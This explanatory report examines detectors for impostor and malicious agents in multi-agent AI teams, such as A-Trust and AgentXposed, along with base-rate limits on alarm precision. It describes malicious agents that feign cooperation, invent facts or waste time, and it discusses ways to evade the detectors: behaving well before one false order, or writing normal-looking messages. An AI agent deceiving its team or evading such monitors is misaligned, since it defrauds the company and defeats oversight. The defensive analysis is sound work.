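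In that version of the attack, the attacker wanted the system to refuse its task, so the malicious messages were likely to look irrelevant or illogical. But a false order to change a supplier's bank account can be clear, relevant and grammatical. A web search would not reveal the supplier's real account number, and none of the six qualities concerns who sent the message.

A-Trust also keeps a record for each agent, and removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries were suspicious. In the tests, this rule caught every malicious agent and removed no honest ones. But those agents attacked persistently, and the record, like a reputation score, offers little protection against an impostor who cheats only once. If an impostor sends 19 ordinary messages and one false order, A-Trust might flag only 5% of its messages, which is a lower rate than it flagged when there was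 no attack.

He et al. discuss but do not test attackers who behave well at first or who write messages to evade the scores. They argue that such attackers could not refine their messages because they could not see the scores, but an attacker might still learn something from which messages got a response.

### Questioning a suspicious agent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, look for a malicious agent that appears to cooperate while it damages the team's work. Their detection system, AgentXposed, can see the task and what each agent writes, but not its hidden instructions. It works in three stages:

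1. A language model gives each agent a score from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, such as honesty and conscientiousness, based on its role and early messages.
2. The system updates the scores as the conversation continues. If they move by more than one point on average, it starts an interrogation.
3. It questions the agents, adapting each question to earlier answers in a way modelled on a police interrogation technique. It then identifies the culprit by how far the scores have moved.

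The personality scores summarise conduct, and the method does not require a model to have a personality. Xie and colleagues tested it on teams answering multiple-choice questions, where the malicious agent argued for inferior answers, changed the question, invented facts or wasted time. Precision, the share of accused agents that were malicious, was 75–84%. Recall, the share of malicious agents that the system caught, was 56–78%. Agents that only wasted time were the hardest to catch. When the malicious agent openly stated false facts or showed a hostile personality, recall was as high as 95%.

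These agents worked under their own names, so the test concerns malicious peers rather than impostors. If an impostor joined at the start, the system would build the profile from the impostor's early messages and have no genuine record to compare with. The method seems better suited to detecting an agent that an attacker takes over partway through a task.

The questions can reveal contradictions but do not establish who is answering. The identity tests that Abbas and Xu's chat models set had the same problem. An impostor with a consistent story may do better on such tests than an honest agent whose answers vary at random.

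### How often an alarm is right

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if impostors are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is false, and a detector catches 99% of false messages but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million messages, 100 are false and 999,900 are honest. The detector catches 99 of the false ones and flags 9,999 of the honest ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

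99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

In general, if p is the share of messages that are false, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest messages that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When impostors are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Catching every false message instead of 99% of them would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest message in 10,000.

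None of the tests above shows that a detector can do this. Edelman and colleagues' probe might, but their clean samples show only that its false-alarm rate is no higher than about 0.14%. If the rate were that high, about 7% of its alarms would be correct. If A-Trust caught 80% of false messages and wrongly flagged 7% of honest ones, only about one alarm in 900 would be correct.

The precision of AgentXposed is misleading for the same reason, because every team in its tests contained a malicious agent. Suppose each team had three agents, one of them malicious. A precision of 80% would mean that the system was eight times as likely to accuse a given malicious agent as a given honest one. If only one agent in 1,000 were malicious, about 0.8% of the same system's accusations would be correct.

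A company can improve these odds by using a detector only where fraud is common. If one in 100 requests to change bank details were fraudulent, half of the alarms from the detector in the first example would be correct. A second detector could also help, but only if it made different mistakes. Two detectors that both rely on writing style would probably both flag the director's hurried message from a phone.

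### What an alarm can justify

An alarm that is right 1% of the time still justifies a quick check, because in the example a flagged message is about a hundred times as likely to be false as the average message. The harness can ask the sender to log in again or sign the message, which an honest agent can do in moments. This check is most useful for requests that would not normally require proof, such as a question about how the invoice system works.

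If the company used a more expensive check, such as one that took $5 of an employee's working time for each of the 10,098 alarms in a million messages, it would pay about $510 for each false message it caught. That is worthwhile for large payments but not for small refunds, as with confirmation by the director. The company could also use the scores to decide which old messages to examine first when it investigates a suspected fraud, since a false alarm there wastes only an investigator's time.

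An alarm alone doesn't justify blocking a supplier, removing an agent from a team or accusing an employee, because nearly all of those affected would be innocent. Automatic blocking would also let an attacker disrupt the company's work by provoking false alarms about honest agents.

The absence of an alarm should not replace a credential check either. In the example, the payments tool should require the supplier's confirmation by telephone whether or not the detector raises an alarm. Only about one unflagged message in 990,000 is false, but that figure assumes that impostors keep writing the kind of message the detector usually catches. If a normal-looking message were enough to change a bank account, they would have a strong reason to learn how to write one.
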